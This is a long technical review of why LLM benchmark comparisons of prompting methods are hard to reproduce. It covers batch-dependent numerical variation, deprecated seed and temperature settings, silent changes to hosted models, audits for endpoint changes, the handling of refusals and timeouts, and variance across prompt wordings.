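Identical requests can get different answers because a reply can depend on the other requests the server receives, which individual users cannot control or even observe. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same replies. Another common explanation is that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, but Thinking Machines reject it for ordinary text generation. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical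 results every time.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) processed texts twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo passes always agreed on the top token. With a small Qwen2.5 model, batching changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 steps in BF16, at 45 in FP16, a finer 16-bit format, and at none in FP32. If each step independently carried the BF16 risk of about 1%, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of at least one change.

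The effect of batch size was irregular. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. In another test, texts of 512 tokens showed no numerical differences at any batch size. At 384 tokens, the gap between the top two scores changed at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. A researcher who tested only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the model's results were repeatable.

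### Twelve configurations of the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). This gave 12 scores for each combination of model, benchmark and number format. The table shows the standard deviation of each set of 12 scores in percentage points.

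| Benchmark | Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| AIME'24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME'24 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
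| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's summary describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". That figure is a standard deviation (9.15 points), so the best and worst of the 12 scores probably differed by far more, perhaps 30 points. The percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses also has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so greedy decoding was apparently no steadier than token sampling for this model on AIME'24, although 12 scores give only a rough estimate.

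The two DeepSeek models vary most because they reason at length before answering, which gives them more chances to diverge. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of reply length for a given question averaged more than 9,000 tokens for these models and about 210 or less for the other two. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, replies diverged on over 90% of questions in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore produce more numerical variation than direct prompting. Numerical variation may also partly explain the differences between computing clusters that Hochlehnert and colleagues found.

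Yuan and colleagues then repeated the test with token sampling at temperature 0.7, comparing averages of many runs across six configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the standard deviation of 64-run averages was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. They attribute such spreads largely to limited precision and warn that BF16 may require substantially more runs.

These figures don't show that numerical variation increases run-to-run variance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, token sampling alone would give 64-run averages a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Numerical variation here seems to have changed which random sample of replies a given seed produces, without making the samples more variable.

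### Near-ties and repeat rates

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished replies. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on each test question, in batches with other randomly chosen questions. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The pattern was similar for all four models and on four types of processor.

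The scores varied about equally for all tokens, but softmax turns the same change in score into a larger change in probability for tokens near 50% than for tokens near 0% or 100%. If numerical error shifts a token's score by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only about 0.1 percentage points.

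Numerical variation also matters above temperature 0. Suppose the software chooses the first of two tokens whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that token's probability. If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the choice changes only for the 2% of draws that fall between those values. But a long reply contains many such choices, so the same seed soon produces a different text, even though the expected accuracy may barely change.

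In 2024, Atil and colleagues documented that models give different answers to identical requests even under supposedly deterministic settings. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) summarizes their results: leading models failed to give identical replies over ten runs, and their accuracy also varied. Atil and colleagues measured agreement in the full text separately from agreement in the extracted answer, and only agreement in the extracted answer affects the scores when comparing prompts.

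Nicholson tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini through the API and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a local machine, sending each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The ratio of distinct replies to requests was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

A figure of 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct replies in 30, although the paper describes it as a reply differing 24% of the time. Two randomly chosen replies would differ 37% of the time if 24 of the 30 were identical and the other six each unique, but about 89% of the time if the seven versions were equally common. The prompts were writing and advice tasks, so the results don't measure accuracy. The local result is odd, since Nicholson ran Llama with a batch size of 1 and fixed seeds, which should have given one reply per prompt.

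### What users can still set

When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it said that replies would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint (a code identifying the server configuration) all matched. OpenAI's current official reference, *Create chat completion*, lists both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. For the seed, OpenAI still offers only a "best effort" and no guarantee. Its newer models also reject a setting that asks for several replies to one request, so researchers have to send separate requests.

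Google also offers a seed but does not guarantee identical replies, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its Azure service, warns that raising the limit on reply length generally makes replies less repeatable, even with a seed. This fits the mechanism, because longer replies contain more near-ties.

Developers are also losing control over sampling. Temperature, top-p and top-k (which restricts sampling to the k most likely tokens) can each return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the October 7 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* advises developers to leave these settings out and steer the model through the prompt. The company's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists sampling settings among those that return an error on that model.

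OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn off reasoning by setting reasoning effort to "none", which some of the models don't allow. Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, reports from Google's migration guide that these two models accept the settings but ignore them, and that later generations will return an error.

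| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | unsupported, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | supported only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | can return an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | has no effect |

An error at least alerts the researcher, but a paper that reports "temperature 0" for Gemini 3.6 Flash would describe a setting that had no effect. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a researcher could set the temperature to 0 for direct answers but not for answers with reasoning. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of temperature, unless the researcher left the temperature at its default for both.

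Providers may also restrict prompts. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 might decline requests to write its reasoning in the reply. If a study scores those refusals as wrong answers, chain-of-thought prompting will look worse than it would on a model that accepts the instruction. The study should therefore report refusals separately.

### "Five seeds" without a seed

In a paper about an API-served model, "five seeds" usually means five repeated requests per question. The researcher may have sent five seed numbers, but another team cannot recover the same replies by sending those numbers again. "Five repeated requests per question, at the provider's default settings" describes the procedure accurately.

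The earlier formulas still apply without a fixed seed. Wang's estimate of run-to-run variance, for example, needs only independent replies from the same distribution. Sampling helps keep the replies independent, since the service normally draws fresh random numbers for each request.

A researcher who wants to measure run-to-run variance should use a different seed for each run or none at all. If every request has the same seed and the service uses it, the five replies may be near-copies, and the variance estimate will be too small.

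Repeated requests at temperature 0 measure only the variation caused by the server's numerical conditions, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than random noise. Five requests sent within a few seconds may follow the same path and agree completely, while five spread over a day could disagree. The computed variance therefore depends on when the researcher sent the requests, and a value of zero does not show that the model is stable.

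### When repeated requests are not independent

Shared server conditions can make replies more alike than independent draws would be. Suppose any two replies to the same question have a correlation of ρ, and a single reply has a variance of σ². The true variance of an average of K replies, compared with what the usual calculation gives on average, is:

true variance = σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

calculated variance = σ² × (1 − ρ) / K

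With five replies and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the true variance of the mean is 0.36σ², but the calculated variance is 0.16σ². The standard error for run-to-run variation is therefore a third too small. Adding runs under the same conditions helps less than expected, because the true variance cannot fall below ρσ².

The question-level standard error is less vulnerable because it uses the spread of the question averages, which already includes anything the five replies to one question have in common. But it becomes too small when a shared condition, such as a fault that cuts off replies for an hour mid-run, affects many questions in the same direction.

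The order of requests can also bias the measured gain. If a researcher runs prompt A on a quiet night and prompt B on a busy afternoon, any effect of server conditions becomes part of the measured difference between the prompts. Sending the two prompts for each question close together, in random order, exposes both to roughly the same conditions. Spreading the runs over several days makes the replies to each question more nearly independent.

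Researchers can check for dependence in their own data. If replies to a question are independent, two requested a minute apart should agree no more often than two requested a day apart. If the close pairs agree clearly more often, this suggests that the requests shared something.

Stored replies are a more serious threat. To save money, some evaluation programs store each reply and return the stored copy when a request is repeated. Five "runs" may then contain one real run and four copies. For prompt A, the estimated run-to-run variance would be zero, and an interval for accuracy on these exact questions would have no width. The question-level standard error would still be right, but only as the standard error for a single run. A majority vote would return the first answer.

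Researchers should turn off response caching before repeating runs. They can also record the identifier and creation time that OpenAI attaches to each reply, since repeated identifiers indicate cached copies.

With prompt caching, the provider stores its computations on the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later requests, but the model still generates a new reply each time. OpenAI does this by default on recent models, with a default lifetime of 30 minutes. Caching can change the rounding because, as Thinking Machines explain, some software adds up the stored and new parts of a prompt separately, which changes the order of addition. The calculations for the first of five identical requests may therefore be rounded differently from those for the next four. At temperature 0, this could make four of the five replies agree for reasons unrelated to the model's reliability.

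### The cost of deterministic serving

Researchers who need repeatable replies can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on hardware they control. Thinking Machines rewrote the main calculations so that the order of addition never depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

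Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. Doing everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as repeatable; fewer than 3.4% of questions produced diverging replies. Higher precision makes a change in the top token rare, while batch-invariant software removes the cause of such changes on a given system. Neither ensures the same replies on different hardware or with a new software version.

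Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to avoid these drawbacks by training small models to prefer their top token by a wider margin. The share of GSM8K replies that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training also changes the model under test, which is a further problem for a study of prompts.

A repeatable score can still be unrepresentative. If the answer to a question depends on a near-tie between tokens, deterministic greedy decoding rounds the same way every time, and further runs cannot average out the effect. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend token sampling with several runs where resources allow, and FP32 for a single greedy run. On a deterministic server, researchers can sample with a different recorded seed for each run, which lets them measure run-to-run variance and lets another team with the same setup reproduce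 every reply. A team making claims about a hosted model cannot do this, so it has to save the replies so that others can check its analysis.

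## What happens when the hosted model or its settings change?

Repeated requests show how much replies vary while a service stays the same, but they cannot reveal a bias that all of a method's runs share. Suppose prompts A and B are equally good, and a researcher runs each five times on 1,000 questions, A in week one and B in week three. In week two, the provider updates the service, which raises the accuracy of both prompts by three points.

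| | Week one | Week three |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 70% (measured) | 73% (not measured) |
| Prompt B | 70% (not measured) | 73% (measured) |

The researcher has only the 70% and the 73%, so the comparison contains three things added together:

measured gain = true gain + service change + chance error

The prompt's true gain is zero, and the service change adds three points. With the variances of the running example, the paired standard error on 1,000 questions is 0.95 points. A measured gain of 3.0 points then has a p-value of about 0.002 and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.9 points, which excludes the true gain. The calculation is correct, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the prompt and the week changed together, so a researcher cannot tell from the 10,000 replies which change caused it.

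More runs reduce only chance error. With 100 runs of each prompt, the p-value would fall to 0.001. The spread between runs doesn't reveal the problem either, because scores within each week have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

### The same two prompts, three months apart

A change to the service can also alter the gain from a prompting method. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. In one task, the models classified 500 primes and 500 composite numbers as prime or not, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

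| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Gain | +24.4 points | +0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Gain | −0.9 points | +15.8 points |

A researcher who tested direct prompting on GPT-4 in March and chain of thought in June would have found that chain of thought led to a loss of 8.5 points. Testing chain of thought in March and direct prompting in June would have shown a gain of 33 points. Neither figure is close to the gain found by testing both methods on the same version, whether March or June.

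The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638. It also called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored 51% only because half of them were. On primes alone, it was right about 2% of the time. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that a prompt's effect can disappear between versions, but not that the model became worse at mathematics in general.

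OpenAI offered both versions under separate dated names, so the change was not silent. A researcher who used a dated name would have avoided it.

### Where changes come from

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new models behind the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. A study that used this alias from May to August could have tested four models but reported them as one. Providers can also redirect a name that seems specific. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters.

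Providers also change the software and hardware around a model. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software but not its weights. In March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 reads images. On 3 November Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. Some watermarks alter token probabilities, while others are designed to leave them unchanged on average. Sonnet 4.6's watermark may be absent when a request sets a non-default temperature, so outputs from two prompts tested at different temperatures might also differ in whether they are watermarked.

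Other changes are accidental. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's replies worse, and InfoQ (2025) reported that the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the affected replies were 20 percentage points less accurate than usual, a benchmark score measured then would have been 3.2 points too low.

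Several companies may host the same open-weight model and get different results. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), even an honest provider chooses a temperature, sampling cutoffs and a default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), usually without documenting them. A default system prompt that asked for careful reasoning would improve the direct answers and shrink the apparent gain from chain of thought. The provider is therefore part of the experimental setup and should stay fixed when a researcher reaches a model through a gateway, which passes requests on to other companies.

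Defaults can also differ between successive models. Claude has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits this setting runs at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5 but ran at high effort on Opus 5, so the same code can test the two models with different amounts of reasoning. Setting the effort explicitly only partly solves this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Opus 5.5 also rejects requests to turn thinking off, so a baseline run on Opus 5 without thinking has no exact equivalent on the newer model.

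Products built on a model have their own defaults. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium, while the API stayed the same. Results from the tool and the API are therefore not interchangeable, even when both use the same model.

Finally, providers withdraw models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its identifier, and requests to it now return an error. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Many journals take longer than two months to review a paper, so a referee could ask for another baseline after the model has been retired.

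### Checking whether the model is still the same

Benchmark accuracy can easily miss a change in the model, because very different replies can get the same score. Several research groups have developed tests that compare the replies themselves.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from an API and from a reference. The reference can be the published weights of an open model, or the same API at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same character or token, and scales the count to give a similarity. It then computes:

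distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the average similarity is 0.30 within each sample and 0.26 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. Two samples from the same model should give a distance near zero. A permutation test gives the p-value by shuffling the replies between the two samples.

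Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each a provider's access point for one model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

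Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

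In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement. They search for short prompts whose first output token varies at temperature 0 because the top candidates are nearly tied in probability. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method needs a temperature at or near zero, which some newer models no longer accept.

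These studies give a rough idea of how often hosted models change. The log-probability study followed 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week study of one endpoint would have about a 6% chance of including a change. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none in a combined 6.9 years, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The near-tie study found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including the Mistral redirection. The two studies used different methods and endpoints, so the difference in their rates does not show that changes became more common.

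Few of these changes have a confirmed cause. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes in the log-probability data. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Hosts of the same model also differ in stability. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sent a fixed set of prompts every few hours to companies hosting the same version of Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a move to different hardware. Because frequent checks create many chances of a false alarm, their system accumulates evidence with a sequential method related to the betting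 test described earlier.

An alarm does not identify what changed. The audit method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of cases in which a different model answered, 61% of cases in which the same model used a different reasoning effort, and only 8% of small temperature changes. An alarm caused by a change of effort is still useful to someone comparing prompts, because that change may matter as much as a change of model.

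An alarm also does not mean that accuracy has changed. On HumanEval, the distance that Gao and colleagues measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Passing the test does not guarantee that the service is faithful either, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out in a study of companies that resell access to well-known models. The test covers only the prompts that the researcher sampled. A dishonest provider could also evade the test by recognising audit prompts or by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. If 10% of requests went to a model that was 20 points less accurate, the score would fall by two points.

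### Refusals, timeouts and substitute models

Even a stable service sometimes returns no usable answer. These failures are missing data, and they can bias a comparison when one method causes more of them.

Many Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and sometimes contains no text. A script that checks only for error codes will treat it as a normal reply, find no answer and score it as wrong. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can raise an error instead.

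Chain-of-thought prompts are especially vulnerable to refusals because a request for written reasoning, such as an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering, can itself trigger one. Anthropic still permits requests for a short explanation of the answer. Two wordings of the same method could therefore have very different refusal rates, while a direct prompt has none.

In a hypothetical run on 200 questions, the model gets 140 right and refuses none with a direct prompt. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it refuses 20 and gets 135 of the other 180 right. On those same 180 questions, it gets 132 right with the direct prompt.

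| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70.0% | 67.5% | −2.5 points |
| Exclude them from the chain-of-thought score only | 70.0% | 75.0% | +5.0 points |
| Exclude those questions for both prompts | 73.3% | 75.0% | +1.7 points |
| Assume all 20 would have been right | 70.0% | 77.5% | +7.5 points |

The five-point gain is misleading because the refused questions were hard. The direct prompt got only 8 of the 20 right, so removing them only from the chain-of-thought results inflates the gain. Removing them from both sets of results makes the comparison fair, but only for questions the classifier did not block.

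The right treatment depends on the claim. Someone choosing a prompt for a product should count refusals as wrong, because a user would get no answer. A paper claiming that written reasoning improves the model's answers would do better to use the 180 shared questions. It should also give the range from −2.5 to +7.5 points, which assumes nothing about how the model would have answered the other 20. Either way, readers need the number of failures for each method.

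Timeouts and server errors are often temporary, so researchers usually retry them. Retrying is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the reply, but it causes bias if long replies fail more often. Suppose half of a model's replies to a question are long and 80% accurate, and half are short and 60% accurate, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If half of the long replies time out and the script retries until one succeeds, only a third of the recorded replies will be long, and the measured accuracy will be 66.7%. Longer time limits work better than more retries. Researchers should use the same retry rule for both methods and should never retry a reply just because it is wrong.

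Truncated replies need a rule as well. If the intended use limits the length of replies, it is fair to count a truncated reply as a failure. Otherwise, the limit should be high enough that replies are rarely truncated. A limit carried over from an older model may be too low. For example, Anthropic advises leaving extra room for the additional thinking on Opus 5.5.

Some services can replace a refusal with an answer from another model. The Claude API does this if the researcher turns on an option called fallback, and it names the second model in the response. For about an hour afterwards, it may also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. It identifies the conversation by its opening content, so after a single refusal, the answers to repeated runs of one question might all come from the second model. Fallback suits a product that must answer, but in a comparison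 of prompts it mixes two models in unequal amounts. Researchers should leave it off or count the second model's answers as failures of the model being tested.

### Running both methods under the same conditions

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model identifiers and explicit settings | moving aliases and changed defaults | changes to serving software, hardware or safety classifiers |
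| Interleaved methods in random order | a change that shifts both methods equally | a change that alters the gain itself |
| Time blocks | locating a change in time | changes that begin and end within a block |
| A new baseline run alongside the new method | out-of-date baseline scores | a baseline model that no longer exists |
| Fixed check questions | detecting changes during or between studies | changes that affect only other kinds of question |
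| Full logs | finding failures and rescoring replies | the need for new replies |

Interleaving means sending both prompts for a question close together in random order. It protects against changes to the service as well as temporary server conditions. In the opening case, if the service improved halfway through an interleaved study, both prompts would average 71.5% and the measured gain would stay near zero. If the change affects the methods differently, the measured gain is an average of the gains before and after it. An interleaved study run half on the March version of GPT-4 and half on the June version would have measured a chain-of-thought gain of about 12 points, which is wrong for both versions.

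Time blocks can expose that problem. The researcher might complete one run of both prompts on each of five days and calculate the gain for each day. A jump in both scores after the second day would suggest a service change, and a jump in the gain would suggest that the prompts reacted differently to it. Every block should contain all the questions, because if half ran in week one and the rest in week three, a difference in difficulty could hide the change. Blocks also justify pairing A's first run with B's first run, since both share the same day's conditions, whereas the run numbers in the earlier example were arbitrary.

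If a researcher develops a new method after measuring the baseline, it is safest to run the baseline again. In the opening case, prompt A would score 73% in week three and B's lead would disappear. The re-run also measures the effect of the service change on A precisely. A's three-point rise has a standard error of 0.27 points, because the questions and wording are the same in both weeks and only run-to-run variance contributes. A cheaper correction, which re-runs the baseline on a few questions and subtracts the rise from the new method's score, assumes that the change helped both methods equally.

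A cheaper way to detect a change is to send the same small set of check questions, with the same prompt, at the start of each block. Accuracy on such a set can reliably detect only large changes. With 50 questions that the model gets right about half the time, and ten replies to each per session, the smallest change between two sessions detectable with 80% power is about nine percentage points. Comparing the text of the replies with a test like that of Gao and colleagues would be more sensitive, and a positive result would be a reason to re-run the baseline.

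The logs should contain each request exactly as the script sent it, including the system prompt and all settings, and each response in full. Response fields such as the name of the model that answered, the reason the reply ended, the token count and the time matter as much as the text. Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, so a log of errors alone would omit them. The script should also save failed attempts and retries, which many programs discard.

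### Replication after retirement

Once a provider retires a model, other teams can still rescore the logged replies, recount the refusals and repeat the statistical tests, but they cannot add runs, try another wording or test new questions. Anthropic may grant researchers continued access to Opus 4.1 if they apply.

Repeating a study on a successor model tests whether the finding extends to that model. If it doesn't, that cannot show whether the original result was wrong. A prompt that helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do nothing for Sonnet 5.5, and the original result may still have been correct, just as chain of thought did help the March version of GPT-4.

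Researchers can prepare for changes to a hosted model by also running the same comparison on an open-weight model from the start. Other teams can repeat the open-weight comparison as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights and the software. It cannot confirm the result for the hosted model, but if the two results agree, the gain is less likely to have come from a temporary feature of one company's service.

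## Do gains from prompting methods survive new wordings and repeated tests?

Even if the model never changes, a significant gain may come from a prompt's particular wording rather than its method. In the running example, prompt B is a single wording. If it reads "Show your working, then answer", its 1,000 replies provide no evidence of how well "Let's think step by step" would work. A claim about the two methods requires testing several wordings of each.

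### Five wordings of each method

Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of each method and tests all ten on the same 200 questions, with enough runs to make run-to-run variance small. The scores are percentages:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 68 | 71 | 70 | 73 | 69 | 70.2 |
| Method B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 74 | 72.4 |

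Method B leads by 2.2 points on average. The standard deviation across wordings is 1.9 points for A and 2.1 for B, so the standard error of the lead is √(1.9²/5 + 2.1²/5), or 1.3 points. An unpaired t-test with 8 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 5.1 points. B may well be better, but ten wordings are too few to establish that.

With only one wording of each method, the researcher could have reported anything from a 7-point gain (75% against 68%) to a 3-point loss (70% against 73%). On a large enough benchmark, both results could be statistically significant, and each would be correct for the two wordings compared. Across the 25 possible pairs, B leads in 19, ties in 2 and trails in 4.

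The test is unpaired because the wordings are numbered arbitrarily, as the unrelated runs were. Scores could be paired if both methods used the same templates. Ariel and colleagues drew 24 templates that differed in instruction wording, separators and layout, and used each one for both chain of thought and direct answers. An awkward layout could lower both methods' scores, so it made sense to compare the methods within each template.

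The ten wordings in the table form a nested design, in which each wording belongs to only one method. Every wording answers all n questions K times. With W wordings per method, the variance of the measured gain is:

variance of the gain = 2τ²/W + ω²/n + 2φ²/(Wn) + 2σ²/(WnK)

- τ² is the variance in overall accuracy between wordings of the same method.
- ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the methods, averaged over their wordings.
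- φ² is the variance that arises because a wording suits some questions better than others.
- σ² is the run-to-run variance per question.

The spread between the five scores reflects every term except ω²/n, because all ten wordings were tested on the same questions. If ω² is 0.05, including the omitted term raises the standard error from 1.3 to 2.0 points. The 2.2-point lead is then barely more than one standard error for a claim about new wordings and new questions.

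Extra questions and runs do not reduce 2τ²/W. If most of the spread in the table reflects real differences between wordings, τ is about 2 points. A study with one wording per method then has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however large the benchmark. The study cannot estimate the variation between wordings from its own data, because it tested only one wording of each method. Detecting a 2.2-point gain with 80% power would take about 14 wordings per method, even with unlimited questions.

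Five wordings run once each require as many replies as one wording run five times. Using five wordings cuts both wording terms in the variance to a fifth and leaves the run-to-run term unchanged.

The different wordings must carry out the same method. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing requires that they share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. One of five prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it broke off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Keeping it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

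### How much does wording change a score?

Early measurements showed very large effects from prompt format alone. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only features such as capital letters, separators and list numbering. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, was 76 points.

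A best-to-worst gap grows with the number of formats tried, so it isn't comparable with a standard deviation. For ten formats with roughly bell-shaped scores, a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. The difference between the scores of two single formats would then have a standard error of at least 3.4 points.

Sclar and colleagues also found that changing the prompt format could reverse a significant difference between the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. When one model led by at least two points under one format, a different format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were significant on one-sided McNemar tests with 1,000 questions. The tests accounted for the choice of questions but not the choice of format.

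*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to paraphrased instructions, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger one's by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is a worst case, because the researchers looked for the pair that disagreed most among the 28,680 pairs that 240 paraphrases of a task can form.

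The right summary score depends on how it will be used. The average score across wordings suits someone who wants to know how a method usually performs, while the score on the best wording suits a developer who will tune a prompt for one product. One method can have the higher average while another has the higher best score.

Newer models are still sensitive, though the amount depends on what changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark prompts with typos, extra spaces, added punctuation, personas and paraphrases while preserving the correct answer. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average drop in points from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind:

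| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |

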